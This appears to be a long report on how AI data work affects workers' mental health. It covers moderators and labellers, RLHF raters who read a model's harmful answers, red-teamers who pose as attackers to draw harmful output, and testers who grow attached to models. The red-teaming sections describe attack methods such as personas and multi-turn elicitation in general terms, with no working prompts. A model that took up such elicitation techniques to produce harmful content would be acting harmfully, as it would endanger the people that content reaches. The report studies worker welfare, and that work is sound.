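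Labellers also mark up thousands of crime-scene photographs to teach a model to write autopsy reports, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller and vice-president of a labellers' association that campaigns for better conditions, said that workers have to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to outline them, and that they received no mental health support. Outlining a wound means looking at it for longer than a moderator, who can remove a photograph of a corpse after a glance. Kanyugi also blames long hours for some workers' anxiety and depression.

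Content moderators create training data too. Each decision labels a post as breaking the rules or not, and a filter needs such labels to learn. According to AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated systems, developers could not build AI moderation systems without this data. During a strike at TikTok in Berlin, the German union Verdi argued that moderators had trained the AI that was about to replace them, heise online's *Berlin* reported.

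Some moderators may not know when their decisions are used to train AI. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (November 2026) reported that moderators in Barcelona had spent years looking at the worst material on social media without anyone telling them what it was for. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) reported that managers had assured them they were tracking fake news, and described their mental health as sacrificed to train AI. It would not be surprising if their decisions were used as training data, since companies build such systems this way, but what managers told each worker is harder to establish from outside.

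Using moderators' decisions to train AI may affect them, even though it doesn't make the videos any worse to watch. In Spence's first survey, moderators who got feedback on how their work helped users had less distress. People who have been misled about the purpose of their work may lose some of the comfort of knowing that it helps users. They may also feel betrayed, which is one possible cause of moral injury. Researchers have not tested either effect in moderators whose decisions train AI.

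### A model's own harmful answers

Raters have to read harmful answers to teach a model to avoid them. In RLHF, a rater may compare two replies to a question about poisoning and choose the less dangerous one, even if both are bad. According to Dawn, workers suing Scale AI say they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as "How to commit suicide?" and "How to murder someone?" The company declined to comment on the lawsuits but acknowledged that some work involves sensitive content. It said workers can stop a task at any time and have access to mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

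Unlike the material moderators see, a model's answer may not describe a real event. Instructions for poisoning someone need not include a victim, and a graphic story may be invented. This may make the answers less frightening, but a rater may worry about what a user would do with the instructions, or feel guilty about choosing the better of two dangerous replies. If this work causes lasting harm, some of it may look more like moral injury than PTSD. That is a guess, because the published accounts rarely separate reading harmful answers from the rest of the job.

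### Users' private conversations

Some raters read what real people have told a chatbot in private. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI. They said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, more often than on similar projects for other companies. Some users talked to the chatbot as if it were a friend or romantic partner, and sent it selfies and explicit photos.

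Meta said that it has strict rules on access to personal data and limits what contractors see, though it permits them to see some personal information on personalisation projects. Human review of this kind is older than modern chatbots. In 2019, journalists found that contractors for Apple and Amazon were listening to recordings from the companies' voice assistants.

The OpenAI contractors in Cox's report also see sensitive conversations. Some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they have written private, apparently unaware that a person might read it. Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests and possible location. OpenAI says it first uses a program to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the program makes mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review.

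These measures protect users' privacy more than workers' health. A program can delete the name and address of someone describing abuse but leave the description untouched. Anonymity may make some conversations more distressing to read. People use ChatGPT as a therapist, so a contractor may come across someone in crisis. OpenAI instructs contractors to escalate "potential safety concerns", but a contractor who doesn't know who the user is can't check on them. The user may be in danger now and, unlike the victim in an old video, could still be helped. A contractor could therefore feel responsible for what happens next, particularly if nobody tells them the outcome.

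Nobody has counted how often raters read about crises or sexual matters. Many conversations are harmless, such as the English practice Katya rated. Smith's article is about privacy and describes no symptoms in the four contractors.

Labellers may also have to collect personal material themselves. Seven Outlier workers told The Guardian that they had searched other people's Instagram and Facebook accounts and tagged them by name, location and friends. Some of the accounts belonged to people under 18. Such work can trouble a worker's conscience even when the material isn't violent. A source told the paper that Scale AI closes tasks when workers flag inappropriate content, does not make workers continue with tasks they find uncomfortable, and does not take on projects involving pornography or child sexual abuse material.

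### What is known about raters' health

No published survey appears to measure PTSD, depression or secondary trauma in raters as a separate group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, find that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who rank a model's answers. Workers may also move between these jobs, so a rater's symptoms could come from material they saw on an earlier project.

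Other publications add little evidence. Al Emadi and Zaghouani conclude that prolonged exposure to hate speech harms labellers, but they rely on studies of other occupations. Their literature review found no research on labellers' wellbeing, and they couldn't interview labellers because they lacked ethics approval. The NGO Equidem interviewed 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines and reported severe psychological harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Meta responded that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support. The interviews are valuable testimony, but they can't establish how many raters are ill.

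Even the records needed to study exposure are often missing. RLHF datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, but not what the rater had seen earlier, how long they had worked or whether they had taken breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that developers should care about this because it could affect their models. Suppose 70% of rested raters would prefer one answer to another, but only 50% of distressed raters would. If half the judgements come from distressed raters, the recorded preference will be 60%, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't correct it. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and have not shown that it happens.

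The closest thing to clinical evidence comes from the Seattle comparison group of Gauthier and colleagues, 26 data labellers and technology support workers. The interviewers found no current PTSD among them, but the researchers had deliberately chosen people who did not expect to process large amounts of graphic content. The group can therefore help to show how such content affects the workers who do see it, but it can't show that labelling it is safe.

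The result is weak evidence even about ordinary labelling. Finding no cases among 26 people is compatible with a true PTSD rate as high as 13%, and only one of the 26 had a trauma that could qualify for the diagnosis. The result may not apply to labellers who spend their days on descriptions of child abuse, or to raters who compare a model's most harmful answers. Gauthier and colleagues themselves warn that risks similar to those of moderation are emerging in other AI work, including red-teaming.

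## Playing the attacker: what red-teaming does to red-teamers

Red-teamers see much of the same material as moderators and raters, but they also help create it. To check whether a model will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer has to ask for it, often while posing as a racist. Some researchers think this can harm people in ways that viewing alone does not. They rely heavily on comparisons with other occupations, because few people have studied red-teamers directly. The main direct evidence comes from an American study that included a handful of red-teamers, a set of interviews in China, and a Korean study of 20 people who red-teamed for 45 minutes.

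### The work cycle

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. A red-teamer first plays someone who might misuse the model, such as a harasser, a terrorist or a sex trafficker. They then invent a plan that person might follow, and finally judge how harmful the model's answers are. Sometimes they play a vulnerable user instead, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice.

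Building a convincing persona can take research. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that they had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there talk, and then work through the material with their team.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version of the task, which the AI company Anthropic gave to online workers in 2021 and 2022. A worker wrote a short note on what they planned to try and started a conversation with a model. At each turn the model gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one, whereas raters usually pick the better one. After about four turns, the worker scored their own success from 0 to 4. Five conversations made up one task, and the worker could then start another.

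Red-teamers also have to document what they obtained from the model and how much damage it could do, so they go back over the material after the conversation ends. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) use the term *interactional labour* for this repeated cycle of playing a malicious person, anticipating harms and recording them. The term distinguishes red-teaming from moderation, where the worker mostly observes.

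Some red-teaming involves much less acting, especially when workers use prepared prompts. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed an outside expert in China who tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Another interviewee attacked weather-forecasting software and paused its sensors. Such work doesn't require imagining oneself as a sadist, so the psychological risk probably varies a good deal between people with the same job title.

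### Why producing harm might differ from viewing it

A red-teamer who gets a model to describe an assault has asked for that description, while a moderator who watches footage of an assault can think of it as something another person did and of their own role as helping to remove the footage. Pendse and colleagues argue that taking an active part in something harmful can change how people see themselves and may lead to shame.

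They draw on the idea of moral injury and on the psychologist Tory Higgins's theory that people suffer when who they believe they are doesn't match who they want to be or think they ought to be. For example, someone who thinks of themselves as kind may be disturbed to find how easily they can write as a bully. Depending on the mismatch, they may feel guilt, shame or anxiety.

Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, described a similar tension after working as red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues quote a motto from the pair's newspaper article: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." In another passage, quoted by Pendse and colleagues, the two expected an image of a dead face, held up by its hair,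 to stay with them for far too long. The American public radio station WBUR (2024), which interviewed Selinger and Leong, described the work as potentially gruelling and traumatic.

Red-teamers who feel guilty can remind themselves that they write abuse to prevent harm, so that the model will refuse the next person who asks for it. Moral injury depends on a person's own values, so people on the same team can react differently. Someone who judges actions by their purpose may feel no conflict, while someone who thinks certain things should never be written may feel a great deal.

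This answer also depends on the company fixing what the red-teamers find. Two men whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had reason to doubt that it would. One said that by the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the system's defenders win. The other said furious managers ordered his team to stop after it exposed a flaw that the defenders could not fix. Ren and colleagues present these cases as organisational failures and do not link them to moral injury. But a red-teamer in this position has produced harmful material without preventing any harm, and has watched others fail to act, which is another possible cause of moral injury.

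### Do the comparisons hold when nobody is hurt?

Pendse and colleagues support their argument with research on people who took part in violence. Several studies found that American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for demographic differences and exposure to violence. This evidence is useful because it tries to separate the effects of doing harm from those of seeing it. But the veterans had killed real people, often while in danger, and those who killed may also have been through worse fighting than the researchers could measure. The findings suggest that a person's own part in violence can matter, but not that typing a violent request has a similar effect.

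Slaughterhouse work resembles red-teaming more closely in some respects. It is legal, repetitive and paid, and there is no enemy. Pendse and colleagues cite studies that found PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts and higher rates of depression and anxiety among these workers, and they link these problems to the killing. Here too, though, the deaths are real, and physically hard or badly paid work could explain some of the depression.

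The best evidence that people can react strongly when nobody is hurt comes from a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the original, published in 1963, Milgram told people to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Mel Slater and colleagues later had participants "shock" a computer-generated woman when she made mistakes in a memory test. Participants knew she wasn't real, but their bodies and behaviour still showed stress. Their stress also rose, though less, when she communicated only by text.

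This experiment makes it harder to dismiss red-teamers' distress on the grounds that they know they are talking to a program. However, stress during an experiment is not a lasting illness, and people's hearts also race during horror films. The experiment also differs from some red-teaming because the virtual woman was the apparent victim, whereas a model that writes racist propaganda is more like an accomplice. The comparison fits better when red-teamers have to insult or threaten the chatbot, especially if they suspect that it might have feelings.

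Actors also take on hostile personas without hurting anyone. Pendse and colleagues draw on acting mainly for protective habits, such as de-roling (a routine for leaving a role behind). But an actor usually speaks lines that someone else wrote, to people who know it is a performance. A red-teamer often invents the lines, may work alone, and has to keep adjusting them until the attack works. If inventing the lines is what troubles people, acting is easier on them than red-teaming. Still, many actors play villains for years without apparent harm, which is a reason to doubt that pretending is dangerous in itself.

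Gillespie and colleagues also compare red-teamers to undercover police, some of whom experience a "loss of self". This comparison seems weaker, because an undercover officer may live under a false identity among real people for a long time, while a red-teamer can drop the persona when the conversation ends.

Higgins's theory withstands these objections best, because people can feel that they have acted unlike themselves even when there is no victim. Red-teamers are less likely to feel guilt about having injured someone. If the theory is right, people who invent their own attacks should feel worse than people who send prepared ones. One red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study found a prepared list reassuring because it let them think "I didn't come up with this". But that is only one person's remark, and no published study appears to have compared the two groups.

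### What red-teamers report

Between June and August 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people, nine of whom did red-teaming, and interviewed 22, seven of whom did. Some people may be in both groups. Five of the nine and six of the seven also did other kinds of work, so the researchers can't tell how much playing an attacker contributed to their symptoms.

The interviews are the best evidence that some people experience the work as the theory predicts. The researchers traced moral injury both to seeing content that conflicted with workers' values and to the adversarial work itself. But severe symptoms did not appear to be common in the survey. Across all 67 people, average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale.

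People tended to sleep worse the more hours a week they were exposed to the content (a correlation of 0.36) and the longer they worked with it without a break (0.43). Red-teamers had an easier routine than most in the second respect, working a median of one and a half hours without a break, compared with three and a half in the whole sample.

Pendse and colleagues make the evidence sound stronger than it is. They say red-teamers report impaired sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, citing Zhang and colleagues and press accounts. But Zhang and colleagues' figures on sleep and nightmares describe the whole sample, most of whom were moderators or labellers. Pendse and colleagues also say that 93.1% of the 188 moderators in Spence's first survey had moderate to severe distress, but the survey's figure was 34.6%.

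The papers are not independent, either. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three, and Gillespie and colleagues' paper is an essay with no new data. So although the papers seem to agree about the risk to red-teamers, they rely on much of the same small body of evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also showed 14 content workers a list of 11 challenges from the earlier interviews, and moral injury was among the three that the group agreed with least. This may not count against the theory, because only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. The others may never have had to play an attacker.

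Their use of support is also hard to interpret. Everyone in the survey reported having access to professional help such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 43 of the other 58 people. With a group this small, one or two more users would have closed the gap. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to seek help. Another interviewee said the wellbeing sessions were not open to vendors' staff, so fewer people may have had access than the survey suggests.

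Gillespie and colleagues warn against treating unused mental health support as proof that red-teaming is safe. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and the organisers took it as a good sign that nobody used the therapists on call. The volunteers may well have been fine, but some people avoid therapy because of stigma, and others may not realise they need it. People who red-team for a job may also avoid it because they worry about losing that job or missing targets.

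Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and five were university researchers. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, so team members looked after one another or kept quiet. One man said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another participant felt guilty about adding to their colleagues' mental harm.

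Much of the strain in these interviews came from viewing and labelling graphic or pornographic images and videos, and so resembled the strain of moderation. One participant compared long, repetitive labelling to taking part in a psychological experiment for an hour or two. The strain of labelling is a reason to be careful about blaming every symptom on the adversarial part of the job, though it does not show that the adversarial part is harmless.

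At one e-commerce company, the harmful work of testing for AI-generated pornography gradually moved from men to women. A woman there said that men had done most of it at first. A male colleague who resigned told her that the material had affected his sex life, and a manager agreed that it could damage men's health. Eventually, women did all of this testing. Ren and colleagues add that managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit.

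This account comes mainly from one person, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so it cannot show how common the practice is. It is still an example of how a company can respond to harm without reducing it. The managers reassigned the work because it made the men uncomfortable, but nothing in the woman's account indicates that they knew it would affect women less.

### Testing a model for prejudice against oneself

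The only study here that measured participants before and after red-teaming comes from KAIST, a South Korean university. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many South Koreans look down on such universities, and all the participants had felt hurt or uncomfortable because of this. For 45 minutes, they tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce prejudiced statements about people like themselves. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

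The participants filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task. The effect sizes in the table compare the average change with how much the change varied from person to person.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 | under 0.001 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 | under 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
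| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive mood | No clear change | – | 0.708 |

The increases in distress and negative mood were large. The fall in group esteem is less certain. If red-teaming had no effect on any of six independent measures, at least one would still have a *p*-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.008. The first three results in the table meet that threshold, but the fourth does not.

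On group esteem, participants became less confident that other people valued their group and felt less worthy as members of it, but their own opinion of the group did not change reliably. Some thought the chatbot was revealing what other people privately believed, and one said it felt as though "the whole world is speaking to me". Reading the output this way may be a particular danger when people test a model for prejudice against themselves, since a red-teamer who writes as a bank robber has no comparable reason to take the answer personally.

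The interviews partly support the idea that success can hurt. One woman said she had succeeded so well that it made her angry, and another felt both hurt and proud. A third felt relieved when an attack failed, because she agreed with the chatbot's refusal. But a man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed, because he had repeatedly drawn on his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior. Another participant felt guilty about pretending that other people's experiences of discrimination were her own. These two were uncomfortable because of what they had to do or say, whether or not their attacks worked.

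People who found the task more frustrating had a bigger rise in negative mood (a correlation of 0.54), and those who said they had tried harder tended to lose more self-esteem (−0.58). Neither correlation shows whether people who succeeded more often felt worse. Both are also imprecise because there were only 20 participants. The true correlation between frustration and negative mood could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

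Many participants also valued the experience. In the interviews, they described feeling capable, learning how easily a chatbot could be manipulated, and wanting to protect others from prejudice. Fourteen of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short, and most said they would take part again. Kim and colleagues call this empowerment, but they did not measure it with a questionnaire, and neither self-esteem nor positive mood improved. The researchers had also introduced red-teaming as a way to make AI safer, which may have encouraged people to describe it in those terms. Even so, the results give no reason to doubt that participants found the task both upsetting and worthwhile.

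The researchers took precautions that many employers may not. They screened applicants with a trauma questionnaire and excluded seven who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and had a meditation break and a debriefing afterwards. Researchers trained in counselling watched for distress. Five of the 20 participants still had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. People with existing trauma symptoms might react more strongly, but the study cannot show whether they do.

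Other features of the study may exaggerate the risk to a typical red-teamer. The participants had all suffered from the prejudice they were testing for, and most were new to red-teaming. The researchers measured their mood straight after the task, before the meditation break, when it was probably at its worst, and did not measure it again in the following weeks. Participants could use free counselling for a week, and none reported lasting distress.

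The study also had no control group, so although it shows that this kind of red-teaming can upset people for a short time, it can't show that writing attacks is worse than reading the results. The participants might have been just as upset if they had only read the chatbot's insults. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some people to write attacks and others to read the resulting conversations, then follow both groups for several months.

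People who have faced a prejudice are especially useful to companies as testers because they may notice subtle forms of it that others would miss, but the work may also hurt them most. A red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted diverse teams because they could catch such subtleties, but warned that seeing repeated insults about one's own identity could have a long-term effect.

### People who enjoyed the work

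The most positive evidence comes from the early Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues, which had by far the most participants. The company paid 324 American online workers to make its models "behave badly", and some conversations involved abuse, violence or self-harm. The researchers found through surveys and informal feedback that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. The workers also felt motivated by the aim of making AI less harmful.

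This is good evidence that red-teaming does not upset everyone, but weaker evidence about people who do it for a living. The researchers had consulted specialists in online safety, warned workers about sensitive content, and encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate. Anyone who disliked the work could stop. The company also paid the people it was asking, and some of them may have been reluctant to complain.

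About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or around 620 conversations each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Workers could complete at least two sets of five conversations an hour, so the busiest group typically spent at most about 60 hours on the task and everyone else at most about three, spread over up to eight months. A red-teamer with the median exposure in Zhang and colleagues' survey, 15 hours a week, would reach 60 hours in a month.

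The busiest workers were probably also those who minded the task least. Their experience is a poor guide to how testing for child abuse would affect an employee who has to do it whether or not they can tolerate it. But it suggests that choice, a clear purpose and limited hours may make the work easier. The Korean volunteers also had a clear purpose and a short session, but the subject was personally painful to them, which may help explain why their mood fell so sharply.

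No larger study following red-teamers over time appears to have come out by late 2026. ETNews (2026), a Korean newspaper summarising a *Financial Times* article, reported that staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, had taken leave because of mental health difficulties. The article linked anxiety and burnout among AI researchers to studying the technology's potential dangers. Someone who fears what a model could do to society may be distressed even without playing an attacker.

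## Emotional attachment to the model being tested

Testers may come to like a model, enjoy talking to it and feel sad when the project ends. This is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem if a tester starts to depend on the model, grieves when the company withdraws it, or rates it too kindly. The only direct evidence about workers is one passage in a company report and some news coverage of an odd event. Researchers know far more about ordinary users who choose a chatbot for company, but testers talk to one because it is their job.

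### Signs of attachment among workers

During early testing of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI noticed people using language that might suggest a bond with the model. The testing included red-teaming and trials inside the company. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives one example: "This is our last day together." OpenAI called these cases benign but wanted to know what might happen over longer periods.

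More than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model between March and June 2024, and 65 took part in a final phase of real-time voice conversations. OpenAI did not report how many people used such language, or whether any of them were upset. The red-teaming also covered the risk that people would treat the model as human, so someone who said a tender goodbye may only have been checking how the model would reply. The example suggests that testers can become attached, but not how often this happens.

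In August 2025, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had just retired. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one speaker as saying, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet". Some guests may have come for the spectacle, since mannequins represented the models and the evening ended with a resurrection ritual. GovTech's *Which recently retired AI model had a real funeral?* reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI attended, but attendance alone does not show that any of them were grieving or had ever tested the model.

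### How attachment forms, and what a tester's job changes

People can form one-sided bonds with television presenters and fictional characters, which psychologists call parasocial relationships. A chatbot replies, which can make the bond feel mutual. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and proposed a sequence of steps. A user first sees the chatbot as able to think and plan, then feels about it as they would about a friend, then talks to it more and reveals more, and finally becomes attached. A single survey can't establish that order, and about half of the statistical links still held when the researchers swapped the two middle steps.

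The chatbot's replies can strengthen the bond. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations posted on Reddit and found that companion chatbots tended to mirror users' emotions and affirm what they said. People probably post their most striking conversations, so ordinary ones may be less intense. Some companion personas also express needs. One user interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love, and users in the study felt responsible for their companions' wellbeing.

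Someone who tests a companion product may receive messages like these for hours a day, from the same persona, while working alone at home. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies intensive or exclusive reliance and a lack of human support as conditions that increase the risks. Technical knowledge may not help much. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, cite psychological research suggesting that people attribute human qualities to machines automatically, even after being told what they are dealing with. Their own focus groups with 30 technology workers did not measure attachment.

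Other parts of the job should make attachment less likely. Testers often change tasks, start new conversations and read each answer for faults. In Anthropic's early red-teaming study, the conversations were short and the answers came in pairs, which must have made it hard to imagine a single character behind them. Raters such as Katya judge other people's conversations without taking part. Testers who type as invented users also reveal little about themselves, which may make attachment less likely because self-disclosure seems to matter for it.

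Resetting the conversation may stop a bond from forming, but it could hurt someone who already has one. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues interviewed 52 people in China who were emotionally involved with a chatbot. Twenty-five described losing their shared history with the chatbot as profound grief or as a traumatic separation from a close companion.

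If the research on users carries over to workers, testers who spend weeks with one companion persona are most at risk, while raters who compare unrelated answers are at little risk. Many jobs fall between the two.

### Experiments in which people had to chat

In three studies, researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot regularly for about a month. These studies are more relevant to workers than surveys of people who use companion chatbots, because the researchers set the schedule and, to varying degrees, the topics.

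In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. They asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing personal or social matters with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi, and told the other 60 to use technology as usual. Attachment scores rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second.

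These percentages make the change sound larger than it was. The researchers measured attachment with a single statement, "I feel attached to" the chatbot, rated on a five-point scale, so moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" counts as a 100% rise. The 33-point difference is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 64, and it would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for making 20 comparisons. A separate question at the end, about whether participants had developed an emotional attachment, gave a clearer result. The active group averaged 2.2 out of 5 and the others about 1.4, both on the "disagree" side of the scale.

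Even so, 36 of the 89 active users said at the end that they felt attached. One cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT, which they felt knew things about them that close friends did not. People whose attachment grew tended to find the chatbot increasingly human-like (a correlation of 0.43). But of the 45 whose attachment grew, 21 denied that it was emotional, citing the chatbot's unnatural style, its limited emotional intelligence and the lack of shared experiences. The researchers had deliberately recruited lonely people and suggested trying to befriend the chatbot as one of the activities, which probably produced more attachment than a typical testing job would.

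*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5.

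The assigned conditions made little difference. Allowing for time spent, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those who typed, and people given personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own. Time spent was more consistently linked to the outcomes. People who talked for longer each day ended the month more dependent and lonelier, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. But participants chose how far to exceed the minimum time, so growing dependence may have led some to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one raised dependence.

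Working on impersonal topics may not protect testers from becoming dependent on a model. Among the heaviest users in the study, those assigned topics such as the history of technology showed more dependence than those who talked freely.

The strongest of the three studies tested the model's manner directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, described feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation. The table shows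 how average scores, on scales from 0 to 100, differed between the warm and cold versions in the four-week trial.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Liking it | +5.4 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Willingness to reveal personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

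Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Half of the participants had a model that remembered their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed this, but it had little effect on attachment. Wiping a model's memory between sessions may therefore protect testers less than expected.

These trials make it plausible that workers can become attached to a model even when they choose neither the model nor the schedule, but they can't show how strong the attachment would be. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the model for roughly two to three hours over the whole month, and a full-time tester could exceed that in a day. More hours might strengthen the attachment, or they might make the model tedious, as the falling appeal of the warm versions suggests. Participants also used one version throughout and did not have to look for its faults.

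### From fondness to dependence

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, distinguish ordinary emotional reliance on a chatbot from overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens a person's own judgement. They treat harm as separate from both. Of 114 conversations from 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, 63% showed at least one behaviour linked to overreliance and 12 (10.5%) showed visible harm. Most conversations with such a behaviour therefore showed no harm, though harm may not always be visible in a chat log.

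The trials also found that attachment can increase without a matching increase in dependence. In Chandra and colleagues' study, attachment rose more among the active users, but about 15% of each group had at least one symptom of dependence at the end, such as feeling unable to cut down. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model neither improved nor worsened people's emotional and social health compared with a cold one.

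In 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the model grew while enjoyment of it fell, which could be an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version of the model instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. When the warm version was combined with personal topics, one more person showed it for every 11. The researchers compare the pattern to addiction, in which people can also want something more while liking it less, but it is not a diagnosis.

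Some signs of dependence in users would mean little in a tester. Long hours with a chatbot may worry a user's family, but an employer sets a tester's hours. Affectionate messages are also ambiguous, because much of what a tester types is role-play. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 purely role-play transcripts because a fictional character's words need not express the user's feelings. It would be more worrying if a tester kept talking to the model after work, turned to it first when distressed or withdrew from friends.

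### Losing the model

Attachment may become obvious only when a model is withdrawn. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users mourned. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who saw GPT-4o as an irreplaceable individual and felt betrayed by the company. One wrote, "I am in full grief mode today". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. Others in the same collection of comments complained about the new model's reasoning or just wanted a choice, so not everyone who protested was grieving. People who post about a lost model are also probably the ones who miss it most.

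Kirk and colleagues observed a milder reaction in people who had not sought out a companion. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Some may have done so only out of politeness, but the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. A tester on the last day of a project is in a similar position, which makes OpenAI's example more believable.

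Testers may also lose access to models more often than the public does, because developers try out many versions and a contractor's access can end with the project. Repeated losses may get easier for some testers and harder for others. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides for users who value it. A worker who had grown close to the model could be affected in the same way, and might be embarrassed to tell a manager.

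### Whether attachment biases the ratings

A tester who is attached to an old version of a model might prefer it to a new one out of loyalty, or be reluctant to report its faults. How much this matters depends on how many testers are attached. Suppose that unattached testers would split evenly between two versions, and attached ones would choose the old version 80% of the time. If one tester in ten is attached, the old version gets

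(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 53% of the votes.

In a team of four with one attached member, it gets 57.5%. These numbers are invented, and none of the three trials compared the ratings of attached and unattached people.

The closest evidence comes from a trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmth made the model more engaging and likeable, but people did not rate it as more helpful. Feelings about a model's manner need not affect judgements of its usefulness, but they can still affect the ratings of testers whose task is to judge its manner.

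The same trial also showed that ratings can mislead before attachment has had time to form. After the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, and so may train models to be warmer than people would want over a month. Companies that move testers between models to prevent attachment keep collecting first impressions, but testers who stay long enough to correct those impressions have more time to become attached.

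## Uncertainty about what the model is

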